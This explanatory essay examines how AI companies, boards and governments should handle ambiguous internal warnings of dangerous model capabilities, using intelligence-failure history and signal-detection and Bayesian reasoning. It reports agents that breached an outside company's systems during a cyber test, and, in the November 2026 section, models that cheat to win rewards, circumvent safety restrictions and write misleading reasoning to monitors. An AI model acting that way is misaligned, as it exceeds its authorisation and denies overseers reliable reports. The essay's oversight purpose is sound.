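# How boards and governments should act on ambiguous internal warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

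## What an ambiguous internal warning is and whom it must reach

An ambiguous internal warning is a report from inside an AI company that a model may be able to do something dangerous, based on evidence that also fits a harmless explanation. The person who brings the report, the warner, is typically an evaluator, someone who tests models before the company releases them. An evaluator knows how the test went and what was wrong with it, but usually has no power to hold back a product. The decision-makers who have that power are executives, board members and, if the danger extends beyond the company, government officials. They did not see the test.

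### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Developers watch mainly for four abilities: breaking into computer systems, helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, automating AI research (which would speed up the building of stronger models), and acting outside human control. Models have already acted outside human control on a small scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents running a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

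OpenAI distinguishes two routes to harm: a malicious person uses the model, or the model itself takes unauthorised actions. A company can largely keep malicious users away from a model by not releasing it. But the model can take unauthorised actions during training and testing, so an internal warning may be urgent even when no release is near.

Several leading developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how they will test their strongest models and act on the results. Each framework defines capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated measures. The upper levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are High and Critical, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, contains the Critical definition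 for cyberattack. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. A word like "many" leaves room for judgement, and no single test covers the whole definition. The thresholds may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

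### Why the first evidence is partial

Evaluators often have only a few runs to judge from. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, was the first to complete it. The institute recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts, and the model completed an average of 22 steps. A tester who stopped after three attempts could easily have seen no successes and reported that the model lacked the ability.

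The model may also still be changing, so a test result can be out of date by the time a board reads it. A later saved version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference between three and six successes. But the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, which is harder to attribute to luck.

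Some tests overstate a model's abilities. Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests understate a model's abilities because the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or letting it work for longer.

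Two sound tests can give different impressions of the same model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside tester's report, Astra solved 63% of the easy cyber challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither solved any at the top level, "Elite". An executive who heard only about the easy challenges, or only about the Elite ones, would have misjudged the model.

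Past experience is also not much help in a field that moves this fast. In November 2025, the UK institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could reliably complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After a revision that large, "no model can do that yet" is a poor reason to dismiss signs of a capability jump, which is an increase in ability that is larger or earlier than the developers expected.

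On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed an ambiguous finding about its own model, Astra. The night before, drawing on a few days of internal tests and the impressions of experts, it had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. It told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary. By 1 September, the company had run more tests, including expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, which it outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026).

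It thus took about three and a half weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. This account is OpenAI's own, and the August announcement does not describe how the finding got from the testers to the company's leadership.

### A running example: the network-attack test

A hypothetical company is three weeks away from releasing a model when an evaluator reports that the model has completed a network-attack test that no earlier model had completed. One machine in the test was misconfigured, and the evaluator does not yet know whether the model would have succeeded without that fault.

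If the fault gave the model access that a real network would have blocked, the result means little. If the model could have found another way in, it has an ability the company did not plan for, and the company chose its safeguards for a weaker model. The fault may also have let the model skip one hard step while it completed the rest by itself, which would still be a notable result.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a similar, public case involving the institute's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)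 points out. The institute still had good grounds to conclude that cyber capability had advanced rapidly, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The invented evaluator, by contrast, has only one surprising result and three weeks.

If the model in the example really can attack networks of this kind, the evaluator's warning is a hit. If the faulty machine explains the whole result, the warning is a false alarm. A miss is a real danger that nobody warned about, as when the evaluator blames the fault, keeps quiet and turns out to be wrong. A warning still counts as a hit if nobody acts on it and it does no good. A false alarm doesn't prove the evaluator did bad work. Anyone who reports uncertain results will raise some false alarms, and an evaluator who never does is probably keeping quiet too often.

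How seriously to take the report depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the danger is present in similar cases before anyone considers the new evidence. If most startling results at the company have come from broken tests, the base rate is low and another broken test is the more likely explanation. In 2026, models repeatedly passed cyber tests that none had passed before, which is a reason to assume a higher base rate. Outsiders can hardly tell how much higher, because companies have more reason to publish a confirmed finding than one they traced to a broken test.

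### From the evaluator to the government

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority to act. In the example, the evaluator would first tell the safety team, which can rerun the test and examine the faulty machine. If doubt remains, the warning goes to the executives, who control the release date. It should then go to a board committee, because executives who have promised a release in three weeks have a stake in the answer. The warning goes to government when the danger extends to people outside the company. Officials can compare reports from several companies, and they have duties towards the hospitals and power grids that an attacker might target.

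OpenAI's 2025 framework has a version of this route. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. For Astra, OpenAI also said it would work with government agencies on testing.

Intelligence services have used routes like this for much longer. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) sets out the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken's division of the process into four steps. The service must observe what an enemy is doing, its analysts must interpret the observation correctly, decision-makers must decide to act, and their action must be the right one. A failure at any step can undo good work at the others.

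For the invented company, observing means running the test and recording the success, and interpreting means working out what the faulty machine contributed to it. The executives or the board then decide whether to act before the release date. They could still choose the wrong measure. For instance, delaying the release would do little if the main risk was what the model might do on the company's own network.

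Copple argues more broadly against waiting for certainty. Military planners distinguish ambiguous from unambiguous warning and associate the unambiguous kind with high confidence. But the label is subjective. Copple describes a planning session in which officers tried for more than 90 minutes to define "unambiguous warning" and came no closer to agreement. Commanders who wait for unambiguous warning may get it too late, as at Pearl Harbor, so Copple wants plans that start from ambiguous warning. In both of the article's main cases the attack came, so they don't show how often waiting would have been the better choice.

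The comparison with AI is also imperfect because analysts cannot ask an enemy to repeat its preparations, whereas an evaluator can repair the machine and run the test again. A short wait for better evidence is therefore easier to defend for a company than for a military, provided someone uses the time to rerun the test.

Mahnken's steps help to find where a warning broke down, while Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes three dimensions for judging how well the whole process went. The analytical dimension is whether the warner understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether the warning reached the people able to act, in a form they could use. The political dimension is how receptive those people were. A board that hears the evaluator out and rejects the warning on its merits still does well on this dimension. Ikani grades each dimension on five levels,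 from full success to complete failure, so a sound analysis that reached an unreceptive executive does not count as a failure on every dimension.

Ikani expects the dimensions to conflict. An evaluator who goes straight to the chief executive saves days but has less time to study the faulty machine. Leaving the fault out of the report might get the warning heard sooner, but it would reduce accuracy and, once the fault was discovered, trust. Speed matters because countermeasures take time to prepare, so every warning loses value after a certain point. For the invented company, that point falls well before the release date, because engineers would need part of the three weeks to build and test stronger safeguards.

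### The staff concerns of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

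Mills gives two technical reasons for the worry. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, sometimes by going around safety restrictions. The strongest models also show less of the written reasoning that human monitors rely on, or write out a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether, and there is debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are and might put profit before safety, which is a complaint about what Ikani calls the political dimension.

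The account is good evidence that the dispute exists and that it involves more than a few people. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead also wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The account is much weaker evidence about the models themselves. The sources are unnamed, and some are outside the companies. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and worried people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The sources also describe a general difficulty of control, while the invented evaluator has a particular test that a colleague could repeat. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) relays the Axios story and does not independently confirm it.

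Neither company disputed the account in the replies that Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

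On 29 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It also said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). This may not have been a new step, since OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Both companies thus publicly accept that the risk is serious. It is unclear from Mills's account whether the staff's concerns had reached either board, and in what form.

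## Why earlier warnings of disaster were not acted on

After most surprise attacks, investigators find that somebody had relevant information beforehand. The political scientist James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure", a phrase Erik Dahl quotes in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008). The reasons nobody used the information in time differ from case to case.

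### Pearl Harbor, 1941: signals among noise

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii, Washington sent "war warning" messages to both commanders there, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Navy and General Walter Short of the Army. According to *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), an official review for the Defense Department, the two men learned that negotiations had stalled and that Japan might strike at any moment. Washington listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Kimmel and Short discussed the warning and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. They were partly right, since Japan attacked the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii.

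Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation researcher, gave the best-known explanation of why the attack surprised the United States in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, the evidence that bears on the real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. In her theory, as RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes it, the Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. The Americans had decoded an order telling Japanese agents in Hawaii to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. But Japanese agents were also watching ships in Manila and Panama, and other reports pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

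The warning signs were also divided between the services. Washington never told Hawaii about the order concerning the ships. On 2 December Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, and he did not tell Short. Short believed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols. It was not, but it had not told him so and he never checked, according to TIME's *Pearl Harbor Report*. Short's reply to the war warning covered sabotage but not reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed. Dorn also describes a misunderstanding about who should act next. The commanders counted on Washington to alert them if Hawaii became a target, while Washington assumed that its warning had already put them on guard.

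About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft to Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was at the information centre for training. According to TIME, he assumed they were American bombers due from the West Coast and told the operators to forget it. Copple, who mistakenly places Tyler in the Navy rather than the Army's air forces, adds that he made no radio contact to check.

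The Army and Navy had long known in general terms that an air attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. The Army's wartime inquiry, reproduced in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, cites a joint estimate that ranked air attack as the primary threat to Hawaii. Dorn concludes that the commanders knew enough to be more vigilant. Kimmel treated an ideal search and no search as his only choices. He had too few aircraft to search in every direction, but he could have posted cruisers and destroyers as lookouts.

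### Yom Kippur, 1973: a fixed idea of the attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had watched Egyptian forces gather near the Suez Canal but misread the buildup because of a theory known as "the Concept". According to the theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, therefore watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a bombing campaign. Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign, and it sent ground troops across the canal instead.

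The Concept was reasonable when Israeli analysts adopted it, because it matched what Egypt's leaders then believed. President Anwar Sadat later decided on a more limited war that did not require the missing weapons, but the analysts kept the theory.

Egypt also made its preparations look routine. From the late 1960s, Copple writes, it held yearly exercises near the canal, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops. About a week before the war, Egypt called up reservists for four divisions, supposedly for the exercise, and on 4 October it sent a reassuring signal by announcing the release of 20,000 of them. Israel's plans assumed 48 hours' notice, the time it needed to mobilise its reserves, so Egypt only had to keep Israel in doubt for two more days, not hide its army. Israel's senior commanders recognised the danger on 5 October and called up part of the reserves the next morning,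 hours before the attack.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, reports that the Israeli command had rated an attack as more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, who might have overruled his intelligence officers, could no longer argue effectively against them. This is an example of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings because earlier ones proved false.

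### Challenger, 1986: proving that a launch was unsafe

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported that June, reconstructed a conference call held the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised on the call against launching below 53°F (12°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at that temperature, and they had found serious leakage past the seals afterwards. The forecast for the morning was below freezing.

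NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. They could not, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. The commission found that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the officials who made the final decision about the original recommendation not to launch.

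The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA was flying with leaking seals because of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something that they would once have treated as a defect. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all. When engineers found damage after early flights, they studied it, decided that the joint had enough margin and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the next decision easier, and they accepted more damage over time.

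Vaughan argues that managers followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Engineers who objected in January 1986 had earlier helped to judge the damage acceptable. Punishing reckless managers would do little to stop a standard from slipping while everyone follows procedure. To catch that, someone has to compare the latest result with the original standard rather than with the last flight. Vaughan's account is still compatible with the commission's finding about the customer, because a slow drift can explain why the seals were still flying, while commercial pressure can help to explain why Thiokol withdrew its objection that night.

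### Ukraine, 2022: one warning, different responses

American and British intelligence warned their governments of a Russian invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, according to Copple. The United States shared its assessment with allies and made much of it public, but France and Germany still doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected a conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

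Copple is a little harsh in blaming a refusal to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious about invading Ukraine. The French were right that an invasion would damage Russia, but wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too. European governments also remembered that Washington had been confident and wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

Even governments that believed the warning did not act on all of it. A former American defence intelligence official, writing in The Cipher Brief, points out that the heaviest sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after the invasion. The official attributes such delays partly to incentives, because leaders who act on a false warning face visible, personal consequences, whereas the blame for ignoring a true one is shared among many people. The delay in imposing sanctions may also have been deliberate, since American officials argued at the time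 that sanctions could deter Russia only as long as they remained a threat.

*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025) reviews a book that distinguishes two kinds of failure. In Type A, an intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not communicate it. In Type B, decision-makers receive the warning and do not act. Ukraine was mostly Type B for the governments that believed the warning, and closer to Type A for France and Germany, whose intelligence services had reached a different conclusion. More persuasive briefings would have helped only where the analysts were convinced.

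### Can better plans or institutions prevent this?

American planners sort warnings into three stages. Strategic warning is high-level evidence that an adversary is preparing for war, ambiguous warning comes with visible military preparations, and unambiguous warning is supposed to come in the last days before war. Copple reports a growing belief among officials that the last stage will always arrive and leave time for final preparations. Israel's 48-hour assumption was an example. If a plan depends on certainty, the enemy also has a clear idea of what to conceal. Copple recommends planning from ambiguous warning instead, based on the adversary's posture and readiness for war.

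In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people often cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and by then it is usually too late. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints part of the foreword.

Copple's argument is weakest on cost. A country that mobilised at every ambiguous sign would mobilise often, and Copple does not estimate how often or how much it would spend. She writes that for every Ukraine there have been dozens of cases like Pearl Harbor, but gives no count. Her argument is much stronger for cheap preparations, such as posting lookout ships, than for full mobilisation.

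Betts is more pessimistic and argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms wear off. He thinks the major failures happen mainly because leaders dismiss correct estimates, and less because analysts miss the data. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or a devil's advocate, either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems.

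Two of Betts's examples show that an obvious remedy for one intelligence failure may not prevent another. In 1973, officials disregarded signs of the Yom Kippur War because the signs contradicted finished, carefully weighed analysis. Having leaders read the raw reports themselves would not reliably solve this problem. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American leaders' preference for the latest raw reports contributed to another failure. After the Yom Kippur War, Israeli reformers proposed several changes, including a central evaluation unit and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. Betts matches each proposal with an American equivalent that already existed before the war, but American intelligence had missed the war too.

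He later made a similar criticism of "fusion" centres, which bring together analysts from different agencies. According to the review in CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, these centres address the kind of division that hurt the Americans at Pearl Harbor, but they reduce competition between analysts and can become new silos.

Failures are inevitable in the long run, but one organisation may still fail half as often as another. Betts himself favours incremental reform (FAS, *In Print*, 2007). In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) draw a practical conclusion from his pessimism. Since no government can eliminate surprise, they propose judging governments by how quickly they combine information, decide and recover. For a company, that would mean deciding beforehand who can postpone a release, so that it loses less time when a warning is late or unclear.

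### What studies of failure leave out

Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is always clear after the event. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war, told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked how likely each ending had been. Each group rated the ending it had been told as more likely than the other groups did, and people were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them. Hindsight can affect an inquiry in the same way. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes Congress's 1946 report on the attack, which suggested that with more imagination "someone should have concluded" that the base was a likely target. By then Congress knew which few reports to pick out.

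Scholars study disasters far more than averted disasters, although Betts has argued, according to War Room, that the averted ones are much more numerous. Few studies count the warnings that leaders rightly ignored. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a leader who dismissed a true warning was careless or was following a rule that usually worked.

Betts tells a story, possibly invented, about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he denied it. He said he was "only wrong twice", which is a success rate of about 96%, but he missed both world wars. His record looks hopeless if judged only on 1914 and 1939 and excellent if judged by the share of correct forecasts, but neither measure accounts for how much harm a missed war or a false alarm would do.

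The Challenger engineers' evidence also had a selection problem. In the discussion before the launch, participants compared the temperatures of only those flights that had come back with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at 53°F (12°C) and also at 75°F (24°C), so temperature seemed to make little difference. The pattern became visible when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights with a joint temperature of 66°F (19°C) or above, compared with all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

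### What successful warnings had in common

Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, tries to correct for this by comparing failures with successes. He finds that warnings succeed when there is precise information about the particular attack and decision-makers are willing to listen and act. He therefore argues, against Wohlstetter, that the Americans were surprised at Pearl Harbor because they had never collected a precise enough signal, not because they had overlooked one among the noise.

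His best comparison is the Battle of Midway, six months later. Navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read only a small part of the Japanese messages they intercepted, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), but they worked out that Japan was planning to attack a place it called "AF", which they thought was Midway. To check, the Americans had the base at Midway broadcast an uncoded message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water.

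Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, still had to choose between rival groups of analysts. Safford (2020), in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, records the argument for preparing. If the Navy prepared and no attack came, it might look silly, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it did not prepare and the attack came, it would suffer another Pearl Harbor. Nimitz prepared, and the American carriers surprised the Japanese fleet.

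Dahl finds the same combination in foiled terrorist plots. In 1993 the FBI had an informant in a group that planned to bomb New York landmarks, and arrested its members while they were mixing explosives. Months earlier, the same agencies had failed to prevent the first World Trade Center bombing, which, according to Dahl's brief for the Belfer Center, made senior officials more willing to listen. General warnings have a poorer record. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, Dahl (2020) recalls that America's intelligence chief warned of a pandemic in January 2019, but the same testimony covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, which were more threats than a leader could realistically prepare for at once.

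This is better evidence than a collection of failures, but it has gaps. Reinhold, who reviewed Dahl's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found the comparison of Pearl Harbor and Midway convincing but several of the shorter case studies cursory. The one on 1973, for instance, covers American intelligence but not how receptive Israel's leaders were. Foiled plots are also hard to draw conclusions from. Dahl acknowledges in *The Plots that Failed* (2011) that groups studying terrorism trials think the government has exaggerated how many attacks it prevented. A plot with an informant inside it is easy both to describe precisely and to stop, so precise warnings may partly be a sign of weak plots.

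The more recent cases that Proctor reviews generally support Dahl, with one exception. In that case, general warnings about hostile business acquisitions had led a government to create new legal powers. When it received a specific warning that a firm connected to Russia was trying to buy a company with critical technology, it could use those powers to act. A general warning can be valuable if someone uses it to prepare.

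A warning can be precise but uncertain, so Dahl's call for precision is compatible with Copple's advice not to wait for certainty. The Midway analysts named a place and a date, and other experts still thought they were wrong. The invented evaluator's report is also precise, so a board would more easily know how to respond to it than to the vaguer staff concerns that Axios reported in November 2026.

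### Where an AI company resembles these cases

The hypothetical company could repeat any of the four failures. The evaluator knows the test result, an engineer knows what the faulty machine allowed, and the executives know how firm the release date is. If the board expects the safety team to speak up again should the matter become serious, while the safety team believes the board is already dealing with it, they have repeated the misunderstanding between Hawaii and Washington.

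A list of capability thresholds can become a fixed assumption about where danger will come from, like the "Concept" that led Israeli intelligence to discount signs of war in 1973. Testers who are watching for a model that discovers new software flaws may pay too little attention to one that breaks in with stolen passwords. Staff may also come to see odd results as normal. If earlier tests had misconfigured machines and nothing bad followed, they may dismiss a new result as another broken test without examining it. Three weeks before release, an executive may ask the evaluator to prove that the model is dangerous, even though the framework requires the company to show that its safeguards are adequate.

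The military comparisons are weakest on deception. Egypt designed its exercises to mislead Israel, whereas a misconfigured machine is a mistake, and there may be no human enemy. The evaluator should still be careful about the model's own account of what it did, since Mills's sources described models that write misleading versions of their reasoning.

An AI company can also repeat its test, whereas the Americans managed only one check of their theory about Midway. Repeating the test helps show afterwards whether the warning was a false alarm. In war this can be impossible to know. Betts notes that a correct warning looks wrong if the enemy calls off its attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise.

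An AI company is at a disadvantage because it sells the abilities that its evaluators worry about. A result that alarms them is also evidence of a better product, whereas an intelligence service earns nothing from an enemy's strength. In The Cipher Brief, the former official describes leading a corporate team that predicted the invasion of Ukraine and persuaded the company to move its people in time. That is encouraging, but it is the team leader's own account, and the company could move staff without holding back its main product. Thiokol's position was closer to that of an AI company. Its managers had a major customer waiting, and they overruled engineers who had raised a specific objection.

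## How strong a warning must be before it justifies action

An evaluator with one surprising test result cannot prove that a model is dangerous, just as the Challenger engineers could not prove that a launch in the cold was unsafe. A board that waits for proof will sometimes act too late, but stopping work at every odd result would prevent almost any release. To set a standard between the two, the board has to estimate how probable the danger is and determine how probable it must be to justify a particular measure.

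### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar. McClelland (2011) applies it to intelligence analysis in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*. An observer sees evidence that varies in strength and raises the alarm once it is strong enough. Harmless events sometimes produce strong evidence and real dangers sometimes produce weak evidence, so every observer will miss some dangers or raise some false alarms.

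The number of errors of each kind depends on two separate things. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell real dangers from harmless events. The threshold is how much evidence the observer requires before raising the alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how language models decide when to act, gives the standard formulas for both:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real dangers that set off an alarm. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set one off. The function z turns each rate into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the alarm is better at telling real dangers from harmless cases, and a higher c means it takes stronger evidence to set it off.

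Suppose that the network-attack test in the running example has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. These rates, invented like all the other figures for the hypothetical company, give a d′ of about 2.1. The safety team could catch 95% of dangerous models with the same test by lowering the threshold, for instance by reporting any model that completes most of the attack. But with d′ unchanged, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 32%. The team needs a better test to get more hits without more false alarms.

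*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a similar example from breast cancer screening. Radiologists who follow up every case with at least a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they follow up at 2%, they might catch 95 and wrongly alarm 50. Both pairs of rates give almost the same d′, so the radiologists are no better at reading the images at the lower threshold.

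Organisations under criticism tend to move their warning threshold without changing their sensitivity. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle in which critics blame an agency for a miss, the agency warns more readily, critics blame it for false alarms, and it becomes reluctant to warn again. McClelland offers two possible examples. American agencies missed the attacks of 11 September 2001, then wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year, in the same waters, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Both pairs fit the pattern, but neither proves that the first error led to the second. Experiments provide better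 evidence, because they show that people shift their thresholds when researchers change the consequences of the two errors.

If nobody sets a common threshold, people use their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks in them. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. A board that hears from several evaluators would need to know how sure each one must be before reporting a problem.

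### From a test result to a probability

A hit rate of 80% does not mean that a model that passes the test has an 80% chance of being dangerous. The chance also depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears when the danger is real as when it is not. For a positive test, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 80/10, or 8.

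Suppose the base rate is 1%, meaning that one in 100 models that reach this test can attack such networks. After one positive result, the odds are 8 to 99, or a probability of 7.5%. The model is still probably harmless, but it is more than seven times as likely to be dangerous as before the test.

The safety team then repairs the machine and runs the test again. If the model succeeds a second time, the odds that it is dangerous rise to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. If it fails, the team multiplies the odds from the first test by the share of dangerous models that fail (20%) divided by the share of harmless ones that fail (90%), and the probability drops to 1.8%. It stays above the original 1% because a harmless model would rarely have succeeded even once.

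This multiplication is valid only if the second result is independent of the first. If the team reruns the test without repairing the machine, a harmless model that got in through the fault will probably get in again. If a second success is then only 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, the probability rises to 11%, but an evaluator who overlooked the fault would tell the board 39%.

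Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against counting prompts that build on each other as separate trials. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. An independent repeat starts from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and uses nothing from the earlier run.

The fault also matters for the first result. The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over tests that go wrong in various ways. If engineers find that this fault would let half of all harmless models succeed, the likelihood ratio of the first success falls from 8 to 1.6, and the probability of danger falls from 7.5% to 1.6%. Examining the machine could therefore change the board's estimate as much as another run of the test would.

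People often overlook the base rate, even in fields with much better data. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate for HIV testing at a company where about 0.3% of employees had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests of the time had only a 13% chance of having it. They also describe a luggage bomb detector, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, that officials expected to produce 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

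### When a measure is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for acting on a probability. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977. If protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth paying for when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Most measures prevent only a share of the loss, which can be written as e, so the rule becomes:

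act if p > C/(eL)

The rule requires the measure's average saving, p × e × L, to be more than C. The right-hand side of the rule is the action threshold, and each measure has its own.

England's Environment Agency published guidance on using this rule for floods, *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013). In one worked example, closing a sluice costs £6,000 and prevents about £300,000 of damage, so the agency should close it once the probability of flooding reaches 2%. In another, a flood warning costs £10,000, mostly in time and expense for the people who respond to it. A warning doesn't stop the flood, so it prevents only about 9% of the damage, or £45,000, and the agency should issue it once the probability reaches 22%.

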